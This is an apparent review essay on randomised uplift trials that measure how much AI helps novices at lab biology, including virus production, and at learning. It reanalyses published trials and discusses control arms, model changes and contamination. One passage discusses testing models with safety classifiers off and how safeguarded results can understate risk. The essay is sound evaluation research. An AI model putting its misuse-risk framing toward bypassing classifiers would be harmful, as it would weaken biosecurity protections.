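The study's preregistered main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three, against 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI arm would have given it the higher rate. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval wide enough to include both a large reduction in the completion rate and more than a doubling of it.

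The results for the individual tasks are more favourable to AI. For the four tasks after pipetting, the table also shows how many people reached a milestone the researchers had set in advance to measure partial success.

| Task | Passed, AI arm | Passed, control arm | Milestone, AI arm | Milestone, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | | |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 75.3% | 64.5% |
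| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | | |

The AI arm passed more often on every task except cloning. The biggest difference, in cell culture, narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. So AI may well have helped with a core task, but that help did little for the full sequence, because fewer than one in five people in either arm passed cloning. This is a real example of the earlier point about attack pathways, that help at one stage is worth little to someone stuck at another.

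Active Site explains the low overall rate by noting that the chance of completing the core sequence is the product of the chances for each task. That is correct only if each chance is the chance among people who passed the other tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the sequence meant passing both cloning and virus production. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each arm would have passed both. The actual numbers were four and five, which suggests that a few participants were good at laboratory work in general. The main result therefore depends heavily on how many such people were assigned to each arm.

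The researchers also looked for progress that the pass marks missed. They divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, running from starting the task to passing it, and a larger share of the AI arm reached 21 of the 22. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17. In both counts the exception is the last step of cloning.)

The score of 21 out of 22 overstates the evidence because the steps are not independent. If each were a separate coin toss, a score at least that high would come up about once in 180,000 tries. But anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. If AI only persuaded ten more people to start a task, and both arms then dropped out at the same rate, the AI arm would lead at every later step without any further help. A fairer measure comes from the study's own model, which took account of the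 order of the steps within each task. It put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Some of the early steps also measure activity more than ability. In cloning, participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Similarly, in the RAND trial on practice networks, AI helped novices most at the start of each attack.

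In cloning, more people reached the milestone with AI than without it (22 against 18), but fewer of them went on to pass (12 against 14). The numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance. Or AI may have helped some weaker participants reach the milestone, where they then got stuck.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. It estimated the risk ratio for the core sequence at 1.32 instead of 0.79, though a ratio of 1, meaning no effect, was still well within the plausible range. The two figures differ because the model lets the result for cell culture, where many people succeeded, influence the estimate for cloning, where few did. This is sensible if AI affects every task in a similar way, but much less so if AI gave good advice on one task and bad advice on another, as the cloning results suggest.

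Final success is the better guide to what a lone novice could do in eight weeks, and the trial found no sign of uplift on that measure. Partial progress matters more for someone who has a year, or a skilled friend to help at the end. The trial can't show how many of the people who were partway through in August 2025 would eventually have finished.

### What the trial left out

The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to acquire materials or set one up. To keep the work safe, the researchers also made the tasks biologically unconnected, so participants never had to join the steps together. They simplified the cloning and supplied the DNA for virus production whether or not a participant's own cloning had worked. The nine people who completed the core sequence of tasks therefore passed three separate tests, but none of them built a virus from its genetic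 sequence. Because of these omissions, the success rates of 5% and 7% overstate the share of novices who could build one. The omissions could also raise or lower the measured uplift, as could the stages missing from planning studies.

Participants also couldn't ask a person for help, study the subject at home or carry on after the eighth week, which made success harder than it might be outside a trial. A post by one of the trial's authors at METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, adds that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work that he couldn't otherwise do. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be considerably harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

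### The wrong pieces of DNA

The researchers had expected AI to help most with cloning. When they calculated how many participants they needed, they assumed that 58.5% would succeed at this task without AI and 85.5% with it. Both arms did far worse than that, and the AI arm had a slightly lower success rate than the arm without AI.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), a group from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' records to find out why. They examined a part of the cloning task done entirely at a computer. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied bank of DNA and then a suitable method of joining them. This is an analytical problem with a checkable answer, so it should suit a language model well.

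Under the trial's original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested any materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct products, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces of DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the participants' notebooks and recoded each person by the pieces they used in their last attempt.

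| Outcome for the 60 people with AI who requested materials | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong DNA | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right DNA but the wrong method | not separated | 4 |
| Made a workable choice but failed afterwards | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Both columns contain 48 failures. Under the original coding, 44 of them (92%) came after a correct choice, which suggests that participants lacked hands-on skill. After the recoding, 31 of the 48 (65%) followed an unworkable choice, so hands-on skill could not have changed the outcome. Only 29 people had made a workable choice, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

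The original coding had a construct validity problem of the kind described earlier. "Requested the correct materials" was meant to measure whether participants knew which materials to use, but a participant who didn't know could meet it by requesting many materials. It was also one of the 22 steps, so any part of the AI arm's apparent lead that came from this step deserves less trust.

The notebooks show where people went wrong, but not why. A participant might have followed bad advice, ignored good advice, or described the problem so poorly that no adviser could have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The trial team also reported that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. Bad advice is a likely cause of many of the 31 failures, though the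 recount doesn't show how many it caused.

### Why 12 out of 29 isn't the effect of good advice

Rodriguez and colleagues say that novices' success rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41%, but that nobody can know whether those who chose the wrong pieces would have failed there anyway. They don't claim that 41% of novices would succeed at cloning if an AI told them which pieces to use.

There is good reason to think that more of the 31 people who didn't make the right choice would have succeeded if they had received the right answer, but the records don't show how many more. The researchers randomly assigned people to AI, but not to making the right choice. The 29 who made it were probably more careful or more capable, and such people would tend to do better at the bench too. If the 31 had received the right answer and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29, there would have been about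 13 more successes, or 25 in total. At a 20% rate, there would have been about six more, or 18 in total.

Participants could try as often as they liked, so coding them by their last attempt can also obscure why they failed. Someone who began with the right DNA and then switched to the wrong DNA would count as having chosen wrongly, even if poor technique caused the first failure. The coding could also hide a problem with choosing, because someone who found the right combination only in the final week, with no time left to make it work, would count as having chosen correctly. Counting first attempts as well as last ones would show how often people switched, and in which direction.

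The more serious limitation for measuring uplift is that the figures of 60, 33, 29 and 12 all describe the AI arm. Control participants chose from the same bank of DNA, and 14 of them succeeded at cloning. If a similar recount found that 25 of them had made a workable choice, their success rate from that point would be 56%, meaning that the AI arm chose slightly better but did worse at the bench. If 45 had made a workable choice, the rate would be 31%, meaning that the AI arm chose much worse but did better at the bench. The final results would be the same in both cases, but AI's contribution would be very different.

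The recount does not change the trial's main finding either. Bad advice was part of what people in the AI arm received, so its effects belong in the estimate of how mid-2025 models affected their performance. But the recount does change the explanation for the finding, and therefore the prediction for better models. More accurate advice might have made little difference if novices had failed mainly because they lacked manual skill. If they failed because they followed a model's advice to use the wrong DNA, a model that gets this right could produce substantial uplift even for novices with the same skills.

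SecureBio has a stake in this argument. Jasper Götting, the first author of the Virology Capabilities Test, works there, and the trial team names his test among the benchmarks that may overstate how useful models are to novices. Götting also sat on the trial's adjudication committee, and the trial's paper thanks two of the reanalysis's authors, Mak and Jon Sanders, for their help. On the other side, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, gave the trial money and had a representative on its advisory board. These ties are a reason for another group to check the recount against the same notebooks, especially because deciding which attempt to count requires some judgement, but they are not a good reason to reject it.

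### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

The other published bench trial with a control group is much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience in laboratory biology. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Their task, getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, took about three days.

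On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the five people with AI and only one of the four remaining controls succeeded, and all four went on to finish the task.

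The results of the second attempt are less clear. The paper reports that one more person in each arm succeeded, which should make four of five in the AI arm and two of five in the control arm. But it gives the control arm's total as three of five, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

Experts also helped participants in both arms who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. The trial therefore compared novices who had AI and expert help with novices who had the internet and expert help. The expert help probably raised completion in both arms, and may have hidden some of what AI could contribute without an expert. Active Site's ban on outside help better matched the situation of an attacker working alone.

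Romero-Severson and colleagues present their study as a pilot, and their advice on design is more useful than their numbers. They recommend a task that very few people can complete without AI, because a task that most controls can complete leaves little room to detect uplift. Active Site's trial shows the risk of making tasks too hard. Fewer than one in five controls passed cloning, virus production or RNA measurement, which left plenty of room for AI to help, but so few people passed in either arm that the results depended on a handful of them. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend splitting a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. Active Site largely did this by supplying the DNA for virus production. Otherwise, the trial would have collected even less information about the later tasks.

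The Los Alamos team goes further and argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, since people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. This is too pessimistic, because random assignment can deal with such differences if enough people take part. Ten people are too few for that, but a study of that size can still show what goes wrong when a novice follows an AI's instructions, which is the kind of observation the team values most.

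### How much of the barrier is hands-on skill?

The two trials are relevant to an older dispute about tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio argue against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological misuse. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they say the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They also point out that "tacit knowledge" has become a label for any kind of know-how an experiment requires.

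Cell culture is the best evidence on their side. It depends on keeping everything sterile and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the control arm succeeded without a teacher. The trial team calls this success rate much higher than anticipated, although its sample-size calculation had assumed 53%. Cell culture was also the core task on which AI seemed to help most. If hands-on skill were the only thing AI couldn't supply, AI should have helped least with cell culture and most with choosing DNA at a computer, but the results were closer to the reverse.

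There is still a case for a hands-on barrier. Of the 29 people in the AI arm who made a workable choice in cloning, 17 failed. Virus production is perhaps stronger evidence, because participants received the DNA they needed and mainly had to choose one other material and do the work. Only 14 people with AI and 9 without it succeeded. Some may have run out of time, since they had to finish cell culture first, but so few succeeded in either arm that there is little reason to think basic skills are quick to learn.

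Much of the disagreement about tacit knowledge comes from using the term for different things. Choosing pieces of DNA is ordinary analysis, which someone can write down and a model can get right. Sterile technique is easier to show than to describe, and participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A third kind is knowing how a particular machine works. When the Los Alamos team tried out a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio, it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A novice could learn the sterile technique from a video and the machine from a manual, so lacking a mentor is a different obstacle in each case. Anyone arguing about whether tacit knowledge protects us should specify which kind they mean.

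### Why high benchmark scores didn't carry over

Active Site chose its models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including one on cloning. The trial team suggests two reasons why those scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. In the AI arm, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to identify a problem.

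The question-answering study by Zhang and colleagues helps narrow this down, because it also tested novices and used some of the same models. Its novices did far better on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI than without it, so they could get useful answers from a chatbot. But someone else had written the questions. When an experiment fails in the laboratory, the participant has to notice the failure, decide which details matter and turn them into a question. In the cloning task, that meant giving the model the right sequences and explaining what the finished product should be. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, which fits the explanation that novices in the laboratory had trouble asking good questions.

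The trial team doubts that using AI more would have helped, because participants who used it more heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence, because the estimate leaned towards heavy users doing better but was too uncertain to settle the question. People who are struggling may also ask more questions than people who are doing well, which could hide a benefit.

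The comparison with the internet matters too, because the control arm had videos, textbooks, manufacturers' websites and old forum threads for eight weeks. A model might know more virology than a virologist and still add little to all that for someone learning to grow cells. (This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues' control participants had the internet as well and still did far worse than those with AI.)

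METR also raises the possibility that the trial understates what the same models could do in the real world. Users may need months to learn to work with a model, and other companies may need months to build tools around it. If so, the trial measured what novices achieved with new models in one summer, while the benchmarks measured what the models already contained.

The explanation with the most direct support is that the models gave wrong advice on cloning, because the evidence includes what participants asked, what the models answered and which DNA the participants then used. But this applies only to cloning and can't explain why so few people in either arm produced virus or measured RNA successfully. Lack of skill, lack of time and the difficulty of the tasks probably all contributed to those results.

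### Newer models, but no newer trial

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Large trials are slow to organise. METR's post puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, about as much as a major biology benchmark, but the trial also took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the faster benchmark tests can still be trusted.

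Meanwhile, researchers have tested newer models without novices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and conclude that future studies could find greater uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. It is meant to include the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that tests based on published figures tend to miss, which makes its questions closer to what a novice would face at the bench.

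Neither approach measures uplift. A model that now picks the right DNA would remove one cause of failure but leave later ones. Most of the 29 people who got past that point in 2025 still failed. Researchers could measure the effect of the choice directly by randomly giving some participants in each arm the correct DNA and method. Comparing their success rate with that of the other participants would show how much the choice had limited novices' success, which the ratio of 12 to 29 cannot show.

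## What exactly are "with AI" and "without AI"?

Active Site compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet. If the control group had used textbooks or 2023 chatbots instead, the AI group would have done just as well, but the measured uplift could have been quite different. A claim that AI doubles people's success means little unless readers know what the control group had. "With AI" needs an equally careful definition, because it can mean anything from a fixed model with its filters off to a product that its developer changes every few weeks.

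### One model, three ratios

Suppose that 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with no tools, 20% with the internet, 30% with the internet and an older AI model, and 36% with the internet and a new model. The risk ratio for the new model is then 3.6, 1.8 or 1.2, depending on which of the other groups is the control.

| What the control arm has | Control success rate | Risk ratio for the new model | Question the ratio answers |
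|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 10% | 3.6 | How much do the internet and the new model together help someone who has neither? |
| Internet with AI blocked | 20% | 1.8 | How much does the new model help someone who has the internet but no AI? |
| Internet and an older model | 30% | 1.2 | How much does the new model help someone who already has the older one? |

The ratio of 3.6 overstates the model's contribution, because the AI arm also has the internet, which doubles success by itself. The ratio is the product of a factor of 2 from the internet, 1.5 from the older model and 1.2 from switching to the new one.

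Whether 1.8 or 1.2 is the better guide depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release the new model should use 1.2, as long as the people it worries about can already use the older model and will keep it whatever the developer does. A government deciding whether to restrict all such models should use 1.8, because the restriction would take away the older model too.

The comparison with an older model matters most for a release, but it also requires the most participants. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 40 people per arm with a no-tools control, 120 with an internet control and 960 with an older-model control. A typical uplift study has about 110 participants in total, which is enough only for the no-tools comparison.

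Researchers can also let control participants use whatever they like. If 40% of them use the older model, the rest only search the web, and the choice is unrelated to ability, then 24% succeed and the ratio is 1.5. This control comes closest to showing what would change if people got the new model tomorrow. But the result applies to one group of people at one time, and readers can't interpret it without a record of what the controls used. If the new model is already on sale, some controls will use it too, and the ratio will move towards 1.

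Actual studies vary more than this. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about controls who had only basic search, and others who had human experts or alternative software. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, list education trials that compared AI with in-class active learning, human tutoring or note-taking. An AI tutor that does no better than a human one could still be very useful to a student who has neither, but a trial against human tutors wouldn't measure that benefit. Contractor and Reyes contrast such estimates with AI's "absolute effect on learning". That phrase is slightly misleading, because their own controls had Wikipedia, a library website and an introductory reading. Every control group has some resources, and one of the practitioners pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, GitHub's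 AI coding assistant.

Romero-Severson and colleagues call uplift "not well defined" and think its definition should follow from an explicit account of the risk. For an unskilled lone actor with little money, for instance, they suggest defining uplift as the ability to complete a procedure with poor, limited materials and no new equipment. A comparison of people with and without AI would then have to specify the laboratory materials and equipment as well as the software.

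### An internet without AI

Most of the misuse studies described so far gave their control arm internet access. That was an obvious choice when chatbots were new, and it also appears in definitions of uplift studies. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, quote one that compares AI with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". But search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so ordinary internet search is no longer free of AI.

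*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how Active Site had to create a version of the internet without AI. The researchers gave participants laptops and phones, and used firewalls on the devices and the network to block every AI tool they knew of, including the summaries in search results. Keeping AI blocked takes constant attention because companies keep adding it to sites that didn't have it before. A firewall also can't remove text that somebody wrote with a chatbot and posted as an ordinary web page.

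The team also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post on them. These rules applied to both arms, but they may have increased the measured uplift, because only the AI arm could still ask questions and get replies. Outside the study, someone without AI could have asked on a forum.

If they couldn't use a new model, few people would fall back on an internet without AI. Contractor and Reyes cite OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. A novice planning an attack in the summer of 2025 could have opened a chatbot as easily as a search engine, so comparing a new model with the AI-free internet overstates how much that model would have helped him. The AI-free control is still the right one for measuring what AI as a whole contributes. It also changes more slowly than people's everyday tools, so it is useful for comparing studies from different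 years. A separate problem is that control participants may use AI even when told not to.

### The Turkish teacher trial

In the spring of 2025, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers at a private school chain in Turkey either to receive an AI assistant for preparing lessons or to carry on as usual (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*). The study included 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools, according to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers had adapted it to the national curriculum. Some of the teachers who received it also got weekly reminders with statistics on their own use.

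Students whose teachers had the assistant reported motivation 0.11 standard deviations lower and found their courses less enjoyable and less interesting. Exam results did not change on average, but they fell by 0.129 standard deviations among students of the lower-performing teachers.

A Hechinger Report story carried by KIRO 7 notes that teachers in the control group, who carried on as usual, were free to use other AI tools. The trial therefore estimates the effect of offering one customised assistant to teachers who could already use ChatGPT or any other tool. This comparison is very well suited to a school chain deciding whether to buy the assistant, but it is much less direct evidence on whether teachers should use AI at all.

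Sungu told the Hechinger Report that, if anything, the findings might understate the risks of relying heavily on AI materials. This would be true if all AI tools did similar harm. Suppose 90% of the teachers with the assistant and 50% of the controls used AI materials, and that using them lowered motivation by the same amount whatever the tool. A 40-point difference in use would then produce a gap of 0.11 standard deviations, so using AI materials would lower a class's motivation by about 0.28 standard deviations.

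The same result could arise even if AI materials did no harm in general. Teachers already using ChatGPT might have switched to the new assistant and got duller lessons from it, in which case the 0.11 would reflect a difference between the two products.

Motivation in the trial fell more in classes whose teachers had already been heavy users of AI, which makes Sungu's interpretation less secure. If the harm came from moving from no AI to AI, those classes should have changed least. This doesn't settle the matter, because heavy users may have used the new assistant much more than other teachers did. A third group of teachers who agreed to use no AI would have helped to settle it.

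Two other teacher trials used different comparisons. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a trial in 68 English schools, compared teachers who prepared lessons with ChatGPT and a written guide with teachers who used no generative AI. This is much closer to a test of AI against no AI, although it tests ChatGPT and the guide together. *Gen AI Platform for Teachers* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) is a registered trial in which every teacher gets an AI platform, but only the treatment group gets extra information and support. If the two groups perform equally well, the support made no difference, but the trial can't show whether the platform itself helped. Any of these three trials could be reported as a test of AI for teachers.

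### What the AI arm receives

A definition of "with AI" should specify how the model was set up as well as which model was used. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment that gave Turkish high-school students GPT-4 in two forms. One behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other gave hints designed by teachers and held back the solutions. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, scores on practice problems were 48% higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutoring version. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the controls, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the controls. If both versions were labelled only "GPT-4", the same treatment would appear both to harm learning and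 to leave it unchanged.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, and how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. They wrote these rules mainly for benchmarks, but an uplift study should report the same details. It should also list the model's tools, because a model that can search the web, read photographs or run code helps people differently from one that only writes text.

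Studies of misuse can test models with or without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Active Site's participants used models without them. The trial therefore came closer to measuring how much the models could help someone who had bypassed the classifiers than how much the public products would have helped. With the classifiers on, the measured uplift would have included the effect of any blocked replies. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers who report only results with safeguards in place can make a model seem less dangerous than it will be once people find ways around them. It would also be a mistake to treat results without safeguards as the risk from ordinary users. Researchers could measure how much protection the classifiers give by randomly assigning some of the AI arm to use models with the classifiers on.

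Training can also be part of the treatment. Active Site gave all its participants a four-hour course on using language models before it assigned them to groups. Its result is therefore the effect of access on people who have had such a course. If only the AI arm had taken it, the result would have combined the effects of access and training. (The trial's paper muddles this slightly by listing the training as part of the AI arm's treatment, although the controls had taken it too.)

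Access also differs from use. Contractor and Reyes told one group of undergraduates that they could use any AI tool while studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay, and gave them a ChatGPT account that was already logged in. About 70% of the group used AI. On a test immediately afterwards, the group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than students who had been forbidden to use AI. That figure is the average effect of having permission and an open account, and it includes the roughly 30% who didn't use AI. A university can use it to decide whether to allow AI, but it doesn't measure how much a student gains by using AI.

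In Active Site's trial, participants chose among three companies' models and could use several at once. OpenAI's models accounted for about 42% of the text the team measured, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. The trial estimated the effect of the whole set of models, used as participants chose, so its result can't be attributed to any one model.

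### When the model changes halfway

The models available to Active Site's AI arm also changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The paper calls these days 28 and 35, which fits the dates only if the days are laboratory sessions. (A figure caption dates GPT-5's addition to week 5, but 7 August fell in the seventh week.) Participants therefore had GPT-5 for at most the last 12 of their 39 sessions, and Opus 4.1 for the last five.

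These additions did not make the two arms less comparable, because the researchers had already assigned everyone at random, the whole AI arm gained access to each model on the same day, and the control arm was never meant to have AI. The difference between the arms is still an effect of the assignment, but the treatment has to be described as the models that three companies offered between 26 June and 22 August 2025, rather than as a list of models.

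It would be hard to work out from this trial what GPT-5 contributed. Comparing the two arms using only results after 7 August would mean comparing dissimilar groups, because only participants who had not yet passed a task were still working on it, and AI had sped up success at cell culture. Comparing participants who switched to GPT-5 with those who stayed on older models would be no better, because participants chose whether to switch.

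A change of model during a trial makes groups less comparable when the version people use, or the group they end up in, depends on what kind of people they are. Active Site ran a morning and an afternoon session and randomised people separately within each. If GPT-5 had been available only in the afternoon, the comparison within each session would still have been fair, and the researchers could have reported two effects, one for each set of available models. If participants had then been free to move to the afternoon to get GPT-5, the keenest might have done so, and neither session's comparison would have been reliable. Comparability also suffers if the AI arm and the control arm do their work at different times, since other things may have changed as well.

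Paskov and colleagues rightly warn against giving participants different versions of the AI at the same time, but the warning applies mostly to claims about a particular version. If a developer moved a random half of the accounts in the AI arm to a new model, the arm as a whole would still be comparable with the control arm, and the estimated effect would be an average over the two models.

Active Site at least knew what had changed. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that his team had designed a study around models that could run code and install software. The team then got many more refusals from what was supposedly "the same exact model", and could no longer access the earlier version. Researchers who don't notice such a change will attribute their results to a model that some participants never used.

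### Baselines that move

Changes in everyday tools affect uplift even when the model under study stays the same. In the invented example, the new model had a ratio of 1.5 against controls who could use anything, because 40% of them used the older model. If 90% of people used the older model a year later, the controls would succeed 29% of the time and the ratio would fall to 1.24, even though the new model's users would succeed as often as before. A series of studies with free-choice controls could therefore show uplift shrinking each year while people's abilities grew.

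Paskov and colleagues use "baseline" for a reference point for comparing results across studies or years, and "control" for the comparison group within one study. One of their interviewees called the danger of a moving baseline a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each new model multiplies the success rate by 1.2, starting from the older model's 30%. Over four releases, the rate rises to 36%, 43%, 52% and then 62%. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor, and worries only about a ratio of 1.5 or more, will never see cause for concern, even though the success rate has doubled. If the developer instead compared the fourth new model with the 20% success rate of people using the internet without AI, the ratio would be 3.1.

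A fixed baseline avoids this but creates the opposite problem. The further the world moves from an internet without AI, the less a ratio of 3.1 indicates about the effect of releasing one more model. Developers need both comparisons, because a small increase can still take the total past an acceptable level.

### What the remedies cost

The practitioners' main remedy for changing models is to pin the version. Developers would guarantee researchers a fixed model for the length of a study, or let them use stored copies in a secure environment. The filters and other settings need pinning too, since a change in refusals can alter the treatment as much as a new model can. Pinning depends on the developers' cooperation, which Paskov and colleagues warn may be hard to negotiate and sustain. A pinned model also becomes less like what people use outside the study. If Active Site had frozen its list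 of models in June, it could have named its treatment precisely, but by late August its participants would have been working without models that the public already had. Adding the new models was reasonable for a trial meant to measure the risk from current AI, but pinned versions would be better for a series of trials meant to show change from year to year.

With several control arms, researchers could study several questions at once, but they would need far more people. In the invented example, the two model arms alone would need more than 1,900 people to distinguish 36% from 30%. That might be feasible for an hour of online questions, but not for eight weeks in a laboratory. A more practical plan is to keep an AI-free internet arm in every trial as a fixed reference, and to add an older-model arm only when there is a release decision to make and the task is short enough to give to hundreds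 of people.

Practitioners also suggested standard sets of control tools for common settings, such as academic research or professional services. These would make studies easier to compare, but someone would have to keep updating the sets, and each update would change the baseline again.

Describing the comparison fully takes almost no effort. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing the label "human uplift study" with a phrase that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative. The description of the Turkish study would then be "a randomised trial estimating the effect of a customised GPT-4o assistant on student motivation and exam results, for teachers in one private school chain, compared with usual teaching that could include other AI tools".

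## Do the groups stay comparable once the study begins?

Even when a study describes its comparison precisely, participants may not stick to it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as patience, but it can't control what people do afterwards. Control participants may use AI anyway, pick up tips from people who have it, or give up and leave. People in both groups may also work differently because they know which group they are in.

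The intention-to-treat effect is the comparison least affected by these problems. It is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not participants followed the assignment. If researchers know the outcome for everyone they assigned, only the assignment or chance can explain the difference. The drawback is that people assigned to use AI may not use it, and people assigned to work without it may use it anyway.

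### Controls who use AI anyway

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating in uplift studies than in drug trials. People in the control group can get a chatbot far more easily than an experimental drug. This contamination usually makes uplift look smaller than it is.

Suppose that AI raises anyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points, from an average of 20% to 40%. In the AI arm 90% of people use it, and so do 15% of the controls. If use is unrelated to ability, the success rates are:

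- AI arm: (0.90 × 40%) + (0.10 × 20%) = 38%
- Control arm: (0.15 × 40%) + (0.85 × 20%) = 23%

The groups differ by 15 points instead of 20, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to about 1.65. Researchers can recover the full effect by dividing the difference in success rates by the difference in rates of AI use: 15 / (0.90 − 0.15) = 20 points.

The division works because the assignment changed whether people used AI for only 75 in every 100. Another 15 would have used it in either group, and 10 would have ignored it in either group. The 15 extra successes per 100 people must therefore have come from the 75, and 15 out of 75 is 20%.

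This reasoning depends on several assumptions. Assignment must affect success only by changing whether people use AI, so the correction fails if missing out also discourages the control group. The study must include nobody who would use AI only when told not to. One person's use must not affect another person's result. The records of use must be accurate, and "use" must mean roughly the same thing in both groups.

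Even then, the corrected estimate applies only to people whose use of AI depended on their assignment. If the 15 who would use AI regardless are skilled users who gain 40 points from it, the corrected estimate is still 20, although the average effect across everyone is 23. The trial can't measure the benefit to those 15 because they used AI in both groups.

The correction doesn't restore the precision lost to contamination. Researchers need about 80 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% at the 5% significance level, but about 145 per arm to have the same chance of detecting the diluted difference between 23% and 38%. Dividing by 0.75 increases the estimate and widens its confidence interval by the same factor, so a result that was too uncertain before the correction is still too uncertain afterward.

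Some practitioners prefer to remove control participants who break the rules, but this can bias the comparison. Suppose the 15 controls in every 100 who use AI are unusually determined, and 40% of them would have succeeded without it. If the whole group would average 20% without AI, the other 85 must have a success rate of about 16.5%. Excluding the rule-breakers increases the gap between the groups from 15 points to 21.5, which is more than the AI's true effect of 20 points. This happens because the exclusion removes determined people from the control group only. If the researchers had kept everyone and divided the 15-point gap by the difference in AI use between the groups, they would still have got 20.

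### Advice that passes between groups

People in the control group can also benefit from AI without using it. Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners worried most about this kind of spillover in classrooms, laboratories, workplaces and training programmes, where people swap advice.

Suppose everyone in the AI arm uses AI and no control does, but half the controls get advice from a friend in the AI arm that raises their chance of success by 10 points. The control success rate rises from 20% to 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. Contamination could produce the same results, but here the usage records show perfect compliance. The difference in use between the arms is therefore 1, and dividing the uplift by it leaves the estimate at 15 points.

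Spillover can also exaggerate uplift. If people with AI work faster and take the only free microscope, the controls do worse than they would have if no one had AI. The same happens if a teacher grades on a curve, because better work from the AI arm lowers the controls' marks. Researchers need to know how participants can affect one another before they can say whether the measured uplift is too high or too low.

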